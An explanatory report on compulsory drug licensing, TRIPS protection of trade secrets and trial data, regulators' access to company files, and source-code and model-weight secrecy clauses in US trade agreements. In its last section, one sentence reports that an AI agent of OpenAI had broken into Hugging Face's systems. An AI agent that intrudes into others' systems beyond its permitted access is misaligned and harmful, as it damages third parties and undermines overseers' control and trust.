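In 2024, Colombia issued a compulsory licence for dolutegravir, a first-line HIV drug, after declaring the previous year that access to it was in the public interest. The patent owners, ViiV Healthcare and Shionogi, argued that this broke the patent rules of the Andean Community, a regional bloc. Make Medicines Affordable's *Colombia Secures Landmark Ruling on HIV Drug Access* (2026) reports that the bloc's court ruled unanimously for Colombia in April 2026. Salud y Fármacos' *Colombia obtiene fallo favorable en el Tribunal Andino por la licencia obligatoria* (2026) reports that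 the legal fight inside Colombia continues.

ITPCru's *Russia* (2026) reports that a Russian appeal court has granted a licence for the same drug. In October 2026 another Russian court ordered ViiV and Shionogi to license cabotegravir, a newer HIV drug, to the same local manufacturer. That order had not yet taken effect when ITPCru's *Russian Court Grants Biokhimik a Licence to Manufacture and Supply Cabotegravir* (2026) appeared.

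### Threats

A government can gain by pursuing a compulsory licence even if it never issues one. In the database of Dunn and colleagues, 49 cases ended without a compulsory licence, 23 of them because the patent owner made an offer. The offer was a discount in 14 cases, a voluntary licence in eight and a donation in one. The systematic review found that the price of the HIV drug lopinavir/ritonavir fell in Brazil after the government threatened to issue a compulsory licence and other countries issued theirs.

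Nobody knows how many of these discounts companies would have given anyway, since they routinely negotiate prices. Beall and Kuhn warn that discount figures usually come from unverified press reports, because neither health ministries nor companies like to disclose them. Other countries also cannot cite a confidential discount, which may be one reason companies prefer it to a licence.

Whether a threat works seems to depend on whether the government could carry it out. Campaigners and patient groups started 32 of the 149 cases, but only three of these led to a licence and eight more to a discount or donation. In cystic fibrosis, for example, Vertex holds the patents on the only drugs that correct the underlying defect, and charges hundreds of thousands of dollars per patient a year in many rich countries. Generic competition could cut that by an estimated 90%. Campaigners started five of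 the six licence cases over these drugs, and two of those five won discounts. Rich countries have been slower than developing ones to turn a request into a licence, and some of their cases failed because of drug regulation rather than patent law.

### Voluntary licences and the Medicines Patent Pool

Patent owners began licensing generic manufacturers before anyone set up a system for it. According to *Global mechanisms to improve affordability of high-priced medicines*, South Africa expanded HIV treatment in 2004 partly with generics that GlaxoSmithKline and Boehringer Ingelheim had licensed. The companies granted those licences after two years in which Beall and Kuhn list South Africa as considering compulsory ones.

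The Medicines Patent Pool, founded in 2010 with support from Unitaid, a global health funder, made such deals routine. It negotiates a licence with the patent owner and offers it to several generic manufacturers, who may then sell the drug in an agreed list of countries. It covered only HIV drugs at first, added hepatitis C and tuberculosis in 2015, and since 2018 has been open to all patented essential medicines. It has negotiated more than 30 licences. By the end of 2017 its HIV licences covered countries with about 90% of adults and 99% of children living with HIV in the developing world.

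For those countries, the Medicines Patent Pool removed most of the need for compulsory licences on HIV drugs. Its voluntary licences avoid retaliation and let several manufacturers compete from the start. But the patent owner has to agree, and its interests shape the terms. The licences often leave out upper-middle-income countries, where a company can hope to charge more. Companies have been reluctant to license drugs outside HIV. The Pool got its first licence for a non-communicable disease only in 2022, for the leukaemia drug nilotinib, and the Pool's *Nilotinib Licence* restricts it to selected manufacturers and a defined territory. Vertex has refused to license its cystic fibrosis drugs to anyone for supply to developing countries.

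Voluntary and compulsory licences can work together. All of the Pool's licences let manufacturers sell outside the agreed territory if doing so infringes no patent, and a compulsory licence in the buying country meets that condition. A country like Colombia can therefore issue a compulsory licence and buy from a factory that already makes the drug with the patent owner's consent.

### Covid-19 vaccines

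In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend TRIPS rules on patents, copyright, industrial designs and undisclosed information for products needed against Covid-19. They argued that compulsory licensing was too slow and burdensome for an emergency, since a government would have to deal with each patent in each country. Opponents, including the EU, replied that the existing rules were flexible enough, an argument that Davies (2022) examines. The United States, initially opposed, backed a waiver in May 2021, but only for vaccines.

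The decision ministers adopted in June 2022 was much narrower. For five years, it lets developing countries license patents on Covid-19 vaccines under a simpler procedure and export any amount of the output to one another. It leaves out treatments and tests. Ministers promised to decide within six months whether to add them, but never agreed. The decision's only provision on secret information is that the duty to protect trial data does not stop a government from approving a vaccine quickly.

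By then supply was no longer the main problem, but even a broader, earlier waiver might not have produced many more doses. Generic firms can usually work out how to make a pill, and a regulator will generally approve the copy if it contains the same substance and reaches the blood in the same way. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines are strands of messenger RNA inside tiny fat particles, and how well they work depends on how the factory mixes, purifies and stores them. No simple test shows that a copy is equivalent, so a manufacturer without the original process has to develop its own and run new trials to prove that its vaccine is safe and effective.

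Vaccine companies keep their manufacturing processes secret. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* concluded that unpublished knowledge, not patents, was the barrier to generic vaccines, and that licensing patents would not expand supply quickly.

In October 2020, Moderna announced that it would not enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic. This was an imperfect test of whether access to patents is enough for others to copy a vaccine. Nobody brought a copy to market, but other companies held relevant patents and the promise was temporary, so investors had reason to hesitate. Still, the contrast with AstraZeneca is strong. AstraZeneca passed its process to the Serum Institute of India, which made more than a billion doses.

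In 2021 the WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool set up a centre in South Africa to develop an mRNA vaccine and teach manufacturers in poorer countries how to make it. Moderna did not take part. Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, used the published sequence of Moderna's vaccine to make a laboratory quantity of vaccine by early 2022, faster than many people expected. Panagopoulos and Sideri (2023), in *From lab to mass production*, call the know-how needed for bulk production an invisible barrier to entry and say that overcoming it depends on a few experienced people. They suggest that the WHO build a store of such knowledge and a register of experts before the next pandemic.

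### Can governments compel know-how?

Nothing in TRIPS clearly forbids compulsory licences for trade secrets. The agreement expressly bans them for trademarks but not for undisclosed information. A law that orders a company to share its process with a licensee, for payment and under a duty of confidence, arguably does not breach Article 39. Dunn and colleagues want national laws to override secrecy whenever a compulsory licence would otherwise be useless. Gurgula and Hull (2021, *Compulsory licensing of trade secrets*) argue that neither patent licences nor a waiver would have sped up vaccine production without a way to compel companies to share trade secrets. The waiver proposed in 2020 would have freed governments from the duty to protect secrets, but would not have required any company to reveal them.

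When two drug companies merge, American competition regulators often make them sell one of their competing products, hand over the manufacturing process and help the buyer's staff learn it. These transfers work partly because the companies want the merger and the regulator can delay it. A company with nothing to gain from cooperating could hand over its documents but leave out what its engineers know from experience, and a government would struggle to tell. *3D Printing, Intellectual Property Rights and Medical Emergencies* also distinguishes written secrets from this tacit knowledge, which outsiders can recover only by long trial and error.

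A disclosed secret also can't be taken back. When a compulsory patent licence ends, the licensee must stop making the drug and the owner regains its exclusive right, but a licensee who has learned a secret process still knows it. That makes a fair payment harder to set and gives the owner a stronger reason to resist. For most countries, the company holding the secret is also abroad. South Africa, for example, can't order a company in Massachusetts to train South African staff.

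The EU had fewer of these problems, since several vaccine makers have factories and headquarters there, but it still decided against forcing companies to disclose trade secrets. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025), which became law in December 2025, lets the European Commission license a patent across the whole bloc during a declared crisis, but only as a last resort, for payment, and for no longer than the crisis lasts. The talks nearly failed over trade secrets. *Dispute over trade secrets clouds EU crisis licensing talks* (Preiss, 2025) reported deadlock in April 2025. When the negotiators settled a month later, *Trade secret guardrails toughened in EU’s agreement on crisis licensing bill* (Preiss, 2025) described the result as a win for companies like Pfizer and Moderna. Under Article 2(3), the regulation "does not impose any obligation to disclose trade secrets".

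Lawyers have looked for a way round this. The preamble also rules out any duty to disclose know-how, but ECTA (2026), an association of European intellectual property lawyers, points out that the binding article does not mention know-how. Article 13 forbids the patent owner from undermining the licensing process, and ECTA (2025) asks whether a licensee could use this to demand the know-how it needs. That seems unlikely to succeed, because the know-how worth having is mostly secret and so already covered by Article 2(3), and because a ban on obstructing the process is weaker than a duty to share know-how. The regulation helps licensees more on data exclusivity. Its preamble calls for EU drug law to suspend that protection for a licensee in a health emergency, so that regulators can approve the licensed product.

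The WHO's member states made the same choice in the Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025. Developing countries had wanted firm obligations to share technology. Under the agreement, governments should promote the transfer of technology and know-how "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly.

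## How do drug regulators see company secrets without giving them away?

Drug companies must give government regulators secret trial results and manufacturing details before they can sell a new drug, even though neither the EU nor the WHO's member states were willing to make them reveal their know-how to competitors. This regulatory review is the closest medical parallel to inspecting an AI system.

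### The approval file

A company that wants to sell a new drug must convince a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European Medicines Agency (EMA), that the drug is safe and effective and that the factory can make it to a consistent quality. *Protection of Data Submitted for the Registration of Pharmaceuticals* (Correa, 2002) describes the evidence required. The company first tests the substance on animals. In phase I of the human trials, it gives the drug to a small group of healthy volunteers, mainly to look for toxic effects. Phase II tests whether the drug works in patients. Phase III often involves several hundred patients over a longer period and should catch side effects that the smaller trials missed. The company must also submit the drug's composition and manufacturing methods. Approval covers one product for one use, so selling the drug for another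 disease, or combining it with a second drug, requires a new application.

Regulators also visit the factories. American law treats a drug as adulterated, and therefore illegal to sell, if its maker refuses to let inspectors in.

Companies show regulators their secrets because they can't sell the drug otherwise. Morten and Kapczynski (2021), in *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*, call submitting trial data a "non-negotiable condition" of taking part in the market. The regulator doesn't need the company's goodwill or any suspicion of harm to get the data, but its leverage depends on the size of the market. The United States accounted for more than a third of the world's drug revenue in 2018, and hardly any company would give that up. Smaller countries have less leverage. When Thailand issued a compulsory licence, Abbott retaliated by withdrawing its applications for new medicines there.

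### What Article 39 requires

Before TRIPS, international intellectual property law did not explicitly cover trade secrets or test data ('t Hoen, 2025). Article 39 of TRIPS added both. Its second paragraph contains the general rule against dishonest commercial practices, and a footnote in the WTO text gives examples, including breach of contract and breach of confidence.

Article 39.3 of TRIPS covers the test data that companies submit to regulators, but only under certain conditions. The government must require the data as a condition of approving a product for sale, so a country that asks for no test data has nothing to protect. The product must be a medicine or an agricultural chemical, so the article doesn't cover software or anything else that governments inspect. The product must also use a "new chemical entity". TRIPS does not define "new", and Correa thinks governments may exclude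 new uses, formulations and dosage forms of a known substance. The data must be undisclosed, so published results don't qualify. Finally, producing the data must have taken "considerable effort", and Correa argues that a regulator can ask the company to prove it made a significant investment.

If the data meet these conditions, the government must protect them against "unfair commercial use". It must also keep them secret, unless either disclosure is necessary to protect the public or the government has taken steps to ensure that nobody puts the data to unfair commercial use.

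Article 39.3 of TRIPS applies when governments require secret data, and it restricts only what happens to the data afterwards. It does not limit what a regulator may demand or read.

### A generic application under two readings

TRIPS does not define "unfair commercial use," and governments have argued for decades about whether the term covers a regulator relying on one company's trial data to approve a competitor's copy.

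Suppose a generic manufacturer applies to sell a copy of a drug that has no patent in the country. If the regulator may rely on the original manufacturer's data, the generic manufacturer only has to show that its product is equivalent to the original. The regulator already knows from the first application that the substance is safe and effective, so it asks for no new trials, and the generic manufacturer never sees the original file. Some regulators will also rely on an approval in another country.

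If a country grants data exclusivity, its regulator must disregard the first company's data for a fixed period, which can last eight years in the EU. The generic manufacturer could in theory repeat the trials, but that would be expensive and would mean experimenting on patients to answer a question that scientists have already settled. A study by WIPO, the WHO and the WTO (2020) found that in practice generic manufacturers don't repeat the trials and instead wait for the period to end.

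Data exclusivity can therefore keep a copy off the market without any patent. A company gets it automatically, pays no fees to maintain it and does not risk losing it in a patent challenge. A patent usually lasts longer, so exclusivity matters most where the patent is weak or missing. In Ukraine, for example, the authorities rejected key patents on the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir. In 2016, the original manufacturer then used data exclusivity rules to challenge a generic version, which lost its registration. The company later agreed to sell Ukraine its product at a lower price.

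The United States has long treated data exclusivity as an obligation under TRIPS. According to Ho (2023), in *Avoiding the TRIPS Trap*, it accused Australia in 1996 and Denmark in 1997 of breaking the agreement by not providing data exclusivity. The European Communities made a weaker claim to the WTO in 2001, that preventing reliance on the data was the "most effective method" of protecting it. Other methods could still be lawful. African countries and India replied that regulators were free to approve generics based on earlier approvals.

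Correa, who took part in the TRIPS negotiations, makes the fullest case against a duty to grant exclusivity. He argues that a regulator assessing a drug's safety is not engaged in commerce, and that it may not be using the data at all if it merely checks that the second product matches the first. On this reading, the rule still forbids competitors from obtaining the file by fraud or breach of confidence, and governments from passing it to a favoured firm. Negotiators also considered and rejected wording that would have required exclusivity.

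Solovy (2022), in *Protection of Test Data Under Article 39.3 of the TRIPS Agreement*, finds critical flaws in the readings proposed by several academics and international organisations. The wording of Article 39.3 offers the drug industry one good argument. It bans disclosure separately from unfair commercial use, and a competitor can hardly misuse a file that the regulator keeps secret, so the ban on unfair commercial use seems to add little unless it also restrains the regulator. Correa's example of a government that helps a favoured firm is an answer to this, though such cases are rare.

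The negotiating history makes Correa's reading more persuasive, because it is hard to read into a treaty an obligation that its drafters took out. No WTO panel has decided whether TRIPS requires data exclusivity. The United States raised the question in a complaint against Argentina, but the two countries settled. The question matters less now, since most large drug markets grant data exclusivity anyway, in some cases because a trade agreement requires it.

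Governments can also let generic manufacturers rely on the original company's trial data but require them to share the cost of the trials. The United States does this for pesticides but not for medicines.

### What the FDA's file on Vioxx contained

Under either reading, the public sees little of the file unless the government decides otherwise. The main argument for letting outsiders see it is the case of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. Vioxx earned Merck about $2 billion a year until the company withdrew it in 2004 because it caused heart attacks and strokes. Independent researchers obtained the evidence only through lawsuits. When they pooled the results of Merck's placebo-controlled trials, they found that the FDA had held data showing signs of the danger nearly three and a half years before the withdrawal. An FDA official later estimated that tens of thousands of people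 had died.

Secrecy was only one cause of the Vioxx failure. A trial published in 2000 had shown more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller, but Merck attributed the difference to a protective effect of the older drug. The researchers who pooled the data also knew what to look for. Still, the FDA had a legal right to the data and received them, but did not act in time. Morten and Kapczynski attribute such failures partly to a shortage of resources. A right of access helps little if the agency lacks the staff or time to use the data.

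### Publication in Europe

Companies and regulators have historically kept confidential much of the data that drug companies submit to regulators (Egilman, Kapczynski and colleagues, 2021, *Transparency of Regulatory Data across the European Medicines Agency, Health Canada*). The European Medicines Agency began to change its practice in 2010 with a policy on releasing documents on request. In 2014 it decided to publish the clinical reports behind its decisions without waiting for a request.

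Before the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes a company's clinical reports, the company proposes which passages to black out, and the agency accepts or rejects each proposal. The agency does not regard most information about safety and effectiveness, including statistical methods and the side effects patients reported, as a commercial secret. Readers must agree not to use the reports commercially, try to identify patients or cite the reports in an application to sell a drug. The EMA stopped publishing new reports after 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed in 2023.

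Companies sued to stop the release of particular documents. In September 2018 the EU's General Court ruled, in a case about a drug for a rare disease, that Article 39.3 does not give intellectual property "absolute precedence" over disclosure. It also refused to presume that clinical study reports are confidential as a whole. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, agreed about the reports in January 2020, when it dismissed two companies' appeals. A company that objects must therefore explain how releasing a specific passage would harm it. These cases concerned requests for documents, but the reasoning also applies to routine publication.

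American drug companies have argued that the EMA's practice and a similar Canadian law violate TRIPS, but no government has brought a case. Ho argues that such laws can satisfy Article 39.3, which has two exceptions for disclosure that policymakers and scholars have largely neglected. The exception for protecting the public is ambiguous, because a government might have to show that it needed to publish the data on every new drug, not just suspect ones. The EU can more easily rely on the other exception, which allows disclosure if the data are protected against unfair commercial use. EU data exclusivity stops competitors from using published reports to win approval there, so the data are protected at least within the EU.

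Protection for companies' data is weaker outside the EU. Once the EMA has published a report, the data in it are arguably no longer "undisclosed", and other WTO members may have no duty to protect them. The EMA's terms forbid readers from using the reports to seek approval in another country, but set no penalty.

Under a 2014 statute known as Vanessa's Law, Canada's health minister can also release confidential business information without the company's consent if the minister believes a product may present a serious risk of injury (Durkin, Sta Maria and colleagues, 2021, *Addressing the Risks That Trade Secret Protections Pose for Health and Rights*).

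### The FDA and controlled disclosure

The FDA decided in 1974 that safety and effectiveness data on new drugs were trade secrets, which it could not lawfully release even if publication would serve the public interest. That decision still shapes its approach. The agency often blacks out much of the trial data it gives to people who make freedom of information requests, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *The FDA and ‘Confidential Commercial Information’* (2024). It does publish some of its own reviews, and a government website carries summary results of many trials. After a lawsuit by Public Citizen, the FDA began posting key documents 24 hours before its outside advisers meet to discuss a drug. It ended a pilot scheme to publish longer clinical summaries without making the practice routine. In 2018 it considered releasing its rejection letters, but it began to do so only in 2025.

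Morten and Kapczynski argue that the FDA could publish far more under existing law. Under their proposal, it would release the study reports and its own assessments for every newly approved drug, with few deletions, and open the older files of a few important drugs. As in Europe, companies would prepare the edited versions and the agency would check them. The FDA estimated in 2001 that preparing one early-stage file would cost about $124,000, far less than developing a drug.

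The FDA would share records of individual patients, and data that a competitor could misuse, only with researchers who applied for them, instead of posting them online. It would check that each applicant was credible and had a legitimate purpose, such as combining the results of several trials. The researcher would then sign a contract not to pass the data on, use them commercially or try to identify patients. The contract could also require prompt publication of the findings. For extra security, the data could stay on a government server, where researchers would analyze them without downloading the files. Casper and colleagues' proposal for model weights works in a similar way.

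Some institutions have tried such controls. Between 2014 and 2018 Johnson & Johnson shared the results of more than 200 trials through a Yale University project that uses contracts and a secure server. Researchers used the results to produce at least a dozen new publications, and Morten and Kapczynski found no sign that competitors had benefited. A database at the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, led to more than 250 articles, also with no reported misuse. But Johnson & Johnson took part voluntarily, and a company with something to hide might not. Morten and Kapczynski accept that no contract or penalty can rule out misuse.

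### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

A government that reveals a company's secrets, or uses them to help a competitor, may have to pay. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) is the leading Supreme Court decision on how this rule applies to data in a regulator's files.

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to register its pesticides. A 1978 law allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to disclose most such data to the public and to use one company's data to judge another company's application. A company that submitted data on a new active ingredient had exclusive use of it for ten years. Competitors could rely on most other data immediately, but had to offer compensation for the first fifteen years after it was submitted. If the companies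 could not agree on an amount, an arbitrator would set it. Monsanto sued, and a lower court blocked the EPA from applying these rules.

The Supreme Court agreed with Monsanto that trade secrets are property. Whether the government had taken that property depended mainly on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, and the answer differed by date:

- After 30 September 1978, Monsanto knew that the EPA could use and disclose its data. It submitted them anyway in order to sell its products, so there was no taking.
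- Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide law did not mention disclosure of such data. A general statute punished officials who leaked secrets without authority, but the Court held that this was no promise of confidentiality. In a heavily regulated industry, Monsanto should have foreseen that the government might one day favour disclosure.
- Between those dates, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed that the EPA would keep them confidential. Breaking that guarantee could be a taking.

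Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not stop the EPA. It could only claim money, and only if arbitration did not fully compensate it for the loss.

An American agency can therefore use or reveal submitted secrets without paying if it sets the terms in advance, the terms are rationally related to a legitimate purpose, and the company submits the data voluntarily in return for a benefit such as permission to sell. Monsanto objected that the government was making it give up its property to obtain a valuable benefit. The Court answered that Congress could regulate pesticides and that companies must accept such burdens in return for doing business. Congress had also kept the disclosure rule fairly narrow. The EPA could not release manufacturing processes unless necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk, and it could not give the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without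 the owner's consent.

Morten and Kapczynski conclude that the FDA could avoid claims over future submissions by no longer promising secrecy. Older files are harder to disclose because companies can point to past promises. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court held that Massachusetts could not make tobacco companies disclose the ingredients of their cigarettes without compensation. The law would have destroyed their trade secrets, and the court saw no convincing public policy reason for it. Morten and Kapczynski think the FDA could give a much stronger reason for publishing data on medicines. Still, the decision shows that a state may lose if it can't explain how disclosure would help the public. AI companies have begun making similar claims against disclosure laws.

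### Does weak protection deter companies?

Drug companies argue that publishing or reusing their data lets competitors profit from trials they did not pay for, including failed ones. In 2010 the American industry association told the FDA that releasing raw trial data could cause "grave competitive harm" and discourage companies from developing new products. Cook (2007) adds in *Regulatory Data Protection in Pharmaceuticals* that protection has become more important as the tests required for approval have grown longer and more expensive.

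Data exclusivity and confidentiality are different policies. Exclusivity stops competitors from relying on the file a company submits to the regulator, while confidentiality stops the public from reading it. A country can publish the file and still grant exclusivity, as the EU does.

The case for exclusivity is plausible where a company cannot get a patent, for instance on a children's version of an existing drug. Colchicine, an ancient remedy for gout, shows both the benefit and the drawback. Several American companies sold it as a cheap generic, although the FDA had never formally approved it. In 2006 the FDA told them to run proper trials if they wanted to keep selling it. One company did so, won approval in 2009 and received exclusive rights, which lasted three years for acute gout and seven for a rare genetic disease. Patients got better evidence about the drug, but the other manufacturers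 had to phase out their versions, and the price rose more than fiftyfold, from 9 cents a tablet to $4.85.

A WHO expert group reported in 2012 that it had found no evidence that data exclusivity contributed materially to innovation for diseases that mainly affect poor countries. It concluded that abolishing exclusivity where it existed would lower prices without weakening the incentive to develop drugs for those diseases. This is unsurprising, since the buyers have little money to repay the research. The finding does not settle whether exclusivity encourages research on drugs for rich markets.

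The claim that publication deters companies has less support. Morten and Kapczynski know of no study that conclusively shows that keeping clinical data secret gives companies a significant incentive to innovate. As a federal appeals court noted in 1983, companies also have reason to object because publication can bring embarrassing revelations about safety. Monsanto's conduct is some evidence against the claim. It told the courts that the 1978 rules destroyed its property, but after they took effect it kept expanding its research and submitting data to the EPA. Those rules gave it ten years of exclusive use for its new ingredients, so its conduct suggests that companies can tolerate disclosure when they keep exclusivity. It is weak evidence of what they would do without secrecy or exclusivity.

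## How did software secrecy enter trade agreements?

Under TRIPS, a government may demand a drug company's secret data as long as it protects them afterwards. A source code clause restricts the demand itself, usually when disclosure is a condition of selling the software in the country. *Digital disruption* (Jones, 2023) points out that WTO law only requires governments to give companies a legal remedy if somebody reveals their trade secrets.

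### A rule aimed at China

American negotiators introduced the clause in the talks on the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among twelve Pacific Rim countries. They wanted to stop governments from requiring foreign companies to hand over technology in order to enter a market. A government that obtains a foreign company's code can pass it to local rivals, who then compete without having paid to develop it. Jones names China, India, Russia, South Africa and Nigeria among the countries that had used the kind of rules the clause targets. In 2014, for example, Chinese regulators drafted rules that would have made suppliers of computer equipment to the country's banks hand over source code. The regulators suspended the rules the next year after foreign companies and governments protested.

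Software companies had good reason to want more protection than TRIPS gave them. Patent and copyright law usually do not protect an algorithm as such, so AI companies often rely on secrecy, but a lawsuit after a leak cannot make the information secret again.

China was not in the TPP talks, so the clause could not bind it. At most, the members could set a standard that China would have to meet to join later. China made a similar promise directly to the United States in their 2020 "Phase One" trade deal, agreeing not to require American companies to transfer technology as a condition of market entry.

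### From the Pacific to North America and Europe

The twelve governments signed the TPP in 2016. Its source code clause covered only mass-market software and left out software used for critical infrastructure. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, but the other eleven countries kept the clause in the TPP's replacement, the CPTPP.

The Trump administration then wrote a stronger version into the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in July 2020. This version was no longer limited to mass-market software, and it also covered algorithms expressed in source code. Regulators and courts can still obtain the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if they guard against unauthorised disclosure. A digital trade agreement between the United States and Japan, in force since January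 2020, has nearly the same terms.

The EU included its own clause, covering source code but not algorithms, in its agreement with Japan and later in its post-Brexit agreement with the UK. The UK agreed to a clause with Singapore in 2022, but with a wider exception that lets certification bodies see source code before products go on sale. Jones takes such changes as a sign that governments had begun to worry about limiting their own freedom to act. Many developing countries opposed the clause throughout.

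The spread of the clause is one of the industry's main arguments for it. In comments to the US Trade Representative, CCIA (2025), an association whose members include Google and Meta, pointed out that other countries had adopted the USMCA's main digital rules in agreements among themselves, and took this as a sign of growing consensus. The EU is the best evidence for that view, since the United States did not force it to adopt the clause. But the UK and Singapore accepted the clause only with an exception that the USMCA lacks, so governments agreed more about stopping technology transfer than about when a regulator may see the code.

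### The American withdrawal of 2023

Supporters also wanted the clause in a wider agreement on electronic commerce that some 90 WTO members were negotiating. The law firm Wiley's *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023) described the proposal on source code that the United States had made in those talks as widely supported.

In October 2023, the Biden administration dropped its support for this proposal and for others on data. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2023) explained that many countries, including the United States, were re-examining their approach to data and source code, and that it wanted to leave "enough policy space for those debates to unfold". The United States remained bound by the clauses it had already signed in the USMCA and its agreement with Japan.

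The business group CCIA (2023) complained that the United States and its close partners had followed one of the abandoned rules for 25 years. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to NSC and NEC on Digital Trade and WTO* (2023), a joint letter from business associations to the White House, argued that making companies disclose code helps cyberattackers. *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, objected on constitutional grounds that Congress had approved the policy by 385 votes to 41 in the House of Representatives and 89 to 10 in the Senate. But those votes were on the whole USMCA, which also covered cars, farm goods and labour rights, so they are weak evidence of what Congress thought about source code.

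The WTO agreement has no source code clause. In March 2026, 66 members, with about 70% of world trade, agreed to apply the agreement provisionally among themselves, and it will formally take effect once 45 have ratified it (Junio 2026, *MC14 in Yaoundé*). It covers matters such as electronic payments, consumer protection and customs duties. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that favours strong digital trade rules, considers it much weaker than the USMCA chapter. The source code clause lost its main sponsor when the United States withdrew, though it might have failed anyway. China took part in the talks, and Jones had noted before the withdrawal that major policy differences were holding them up.

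### New Zealand and the Waitangi Tribunal

New Zealand's doubts began when Māori claimants asked the Waitangi Tribunal to examine the digital rules in the CPTPP, partly because they were concerned about who would control Māori data. The Tribunal hears claims that the government has broken the Treaty of Waitangi, which Britain and Māori chiefs signed in 1840.

In November 2021 the Waitangi Tribunal (2021) found that the CPTPP's articles on data flows, data storage and source code, taken together, created significant risks to Māori interests, and that the government had failed in its duty to protect those interests. The agreement contains exceptions, including one for the Treaty of Waitangi, but the Tribunal did not think they gave enough protection. It also found a material risk of "regulatory chill", meaning that a government may give up a lawful measure because it fears a trade complaint,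 though it acknowledged that such risks are hard to measure.

The Tribunal made no recommendations, partly because the government had already begun to consult Māori more seriously. In its *Wai 2522 E-commerce Report* (2022), New Zealand's foreign ministry told the trade minister that officials had changed their negotiating positions and won new language on Māori interests in the digital chapter of the agreement with the EU. Ngā Toki Whakarururanga, a body that the claimants helped set up, argues in *Mātauranga Māori, Data and Digital Trade* that the government's agreement with the UK still failed to remedy the breach. The CPTPP clause itself did not change. New Zealand would have needed the other members' consent to change it, and the Tribunal had accepted that rapid change was unlikely.

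### The return through tariff deals

After Trump returned to office in 2025, the United States revived the clause in its Agreements on Reciprocal Trade. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements*, updated in August 2026, lists ten of these bilateral tariff deals, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. All ten contain a source code clause. Jones does not name any of the ten partners as having used the kind of rules the clause was meant to stop.

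The wording is almost the same in every deal, and broader than in the USMCA. The partner may not require American companies to hand over or give access to their technology, manufacturing methods, code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. It also may not make them buy or favour a particular technology. The exception for specific investigations and court cases comes from the USMCA.

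In the new agreements, only the partner makes this promise, whereas under the USMCA the United States accepted the same limits as Mexico and Canada. In the agreement with Taiwan, however, the two sides affirm that the United States has no such rules for Taiwanese companies.

The deals differ mainly in their exceptions. CCIA says that most of them exclude government purchasing, but only five of the clauses it reprints do so: those for Argentina, Bangladesh, Ecuador, Indonesia and Malaysia. Malaysia obtained the broadest exceptions. It may require access to software that runs critical infrastructure, order changes to code so that software complies with the law, and take measures to protect the financial system. Bangladesh's clause covers only involuntary transfers and does not affect commercial contracts. Malaysia's extra exceptions suggest that partners had some bargaining power, or at least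 that those who asked for more could get it.

A government that thinks the other has broken the agreement should seek consultations "when practicable", and may then act under its own law without a ruling from an independent panel. The agreement with Bangladesh, for example, lets the United States restore its original tariff on some or all Bangladeshi goods. The Supreme Court's ruling against those tariffs has weakened this threat, at least for now. All the deals except Cambodia's also expressly allow either side to impose further tariffs, for example to protect its national security. The partner country therefore promises not to demand access to source code without any firm assurance about the tariff it will pay.

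Each deal takes effect only after both sides have completed their domestic procedures and notified each other. CCIA hopes the wording will serve as a model for later agreements. The United States has also announced less formal frameworks with the EU, India, South Korea and the UK, which CCIA expects to lead to binding deals.

### Model weights and the USMCA review

The USMCA requires its members to review it after six years, and the US Trade Representative invited comments on the review in September 2025. CCIA asked the government to keep the digital chapter unchanged and add an annex on AI. In the annex, the three countries would promise not to require companies to disclose model weights as a condition of marketing an AI application. They would also treat models with open and closed weights alike, accept one another's safety assessments, and confirm that the digital chapter applies to AI.

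CCIA would have had less reason to ask if the existing clause clearly protected weights, which are not code that people write. The newer deals may already protect weights, since "other proprietary knowledge" arguably includes them.

Other industry groups mostly asked the government to keep the existing rules. The Consumer Technology Association praised the USMCA for stopping governments from demanding source code, encryption keys and algorithms as a condition of market access. The campaign group Public Citizen reviewed the comments of nine organisations, including CCIA, ITIF and the US Chamber of Commerce. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review* (2025) argued that access to model weights can be essential for independent audits, finding security flaws and checking companies' safety claims.

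CCIA had asked only that governments not make companies disclose model weights in order to sell an AI application, which would still let a regulator ask how a model behaves. Critics described the request more broadly. Public Citizen called it a ban on "requesting information on AI model weights" as a condition of market access. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky (2026) went further, calling it a ban on requesting information about how weights operate. But the critics had some reason to suspect wider aims, because an earlier CCIA comment, quoted in Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026), had listed forced disclosure of "source code, algorithms, model weights and training data" among threats to the cross-border supply of AI services.

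Warren and Schakowsky sent their letter to Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, on 22 July 2026, a day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They asked Greer to reject any extension of the secrecy rules and to remove the source code clause from the USMCA. They also asked whether officials had promised such rules in return for donations to Trump's campaign, his presidential library or the White House ballroom, but offered no evidence that they had. A larger group of members of Congress (2025) had already urged Greer to remove or revise any USMCA provisions that would prevent Congress from regulating large technology companies.

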